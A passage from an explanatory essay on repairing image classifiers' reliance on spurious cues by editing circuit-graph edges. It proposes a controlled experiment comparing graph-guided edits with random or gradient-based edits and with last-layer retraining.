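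The hybrid tests the idea under favourable conditions, because its last layer trained throughout on a full set of clean images, whereas an engineer would normally retrain that layer afterwards, perhaps with only a few dozen suitable photographs. Even so, retraining the last layer is simple, takes little computation and needs no graph, so a graph-guided repair should have to beat it first. Ahmad, Sun, Shah, Żukowska and their colleagues don't compare any of their repairs with it. Shah and colleagues describe their gains on Waterbirds and CelebA as comparable to those of specialised training methods, but they don't run the methods side by side.

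### An experiment to test the graph's structure

To find out whether a graph's edges help with repair, an experimenter should keep the fault, the network and the type of change the same and vary only where the change happens. A planted cue would be best, since the experimenter then knows exactly what the classifier should ignore. The same small set of images would serve to choose the targets in each case:

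1. Weaken the edges in the graph.
2. Weaken every outgoing edge of the same units, which ignores the graph's choice of edges.
3. Weaken the same number of random edges between units in the graph.
4. Weaken the same number of edges with the largest gradients or the largest single effects.
5. Retrain the last layer on the same images.

The most direct test of structure is to compare repairing only the graph's edges with repairing all the outgoing edges of the same units. The first repair should work better when a unit has more than one use, like the wheel unit that fed both the car and truck scores. If a unit responds only to graffiti, the two repairs should work equally well.

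The experimenter should test each repair at several strengths, because a single setting can favour one method by chance. They could increase the strength until accuracy on clean images falls by one point, then compare how much of the fault remains. The tests should use new images with other versions of the cue, such as graffiti in different colours and places, and should measure accuracy for every class. The circuits should come from several image samples and several trained networks, since the circuit can change from one sample to the next.

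If the graph's edges give better repairs only for units with several uses, an engineer wouldn't need a complete graph. They could start with a list of units, silence each one, and trace edges only for those whose removal damages other classes.
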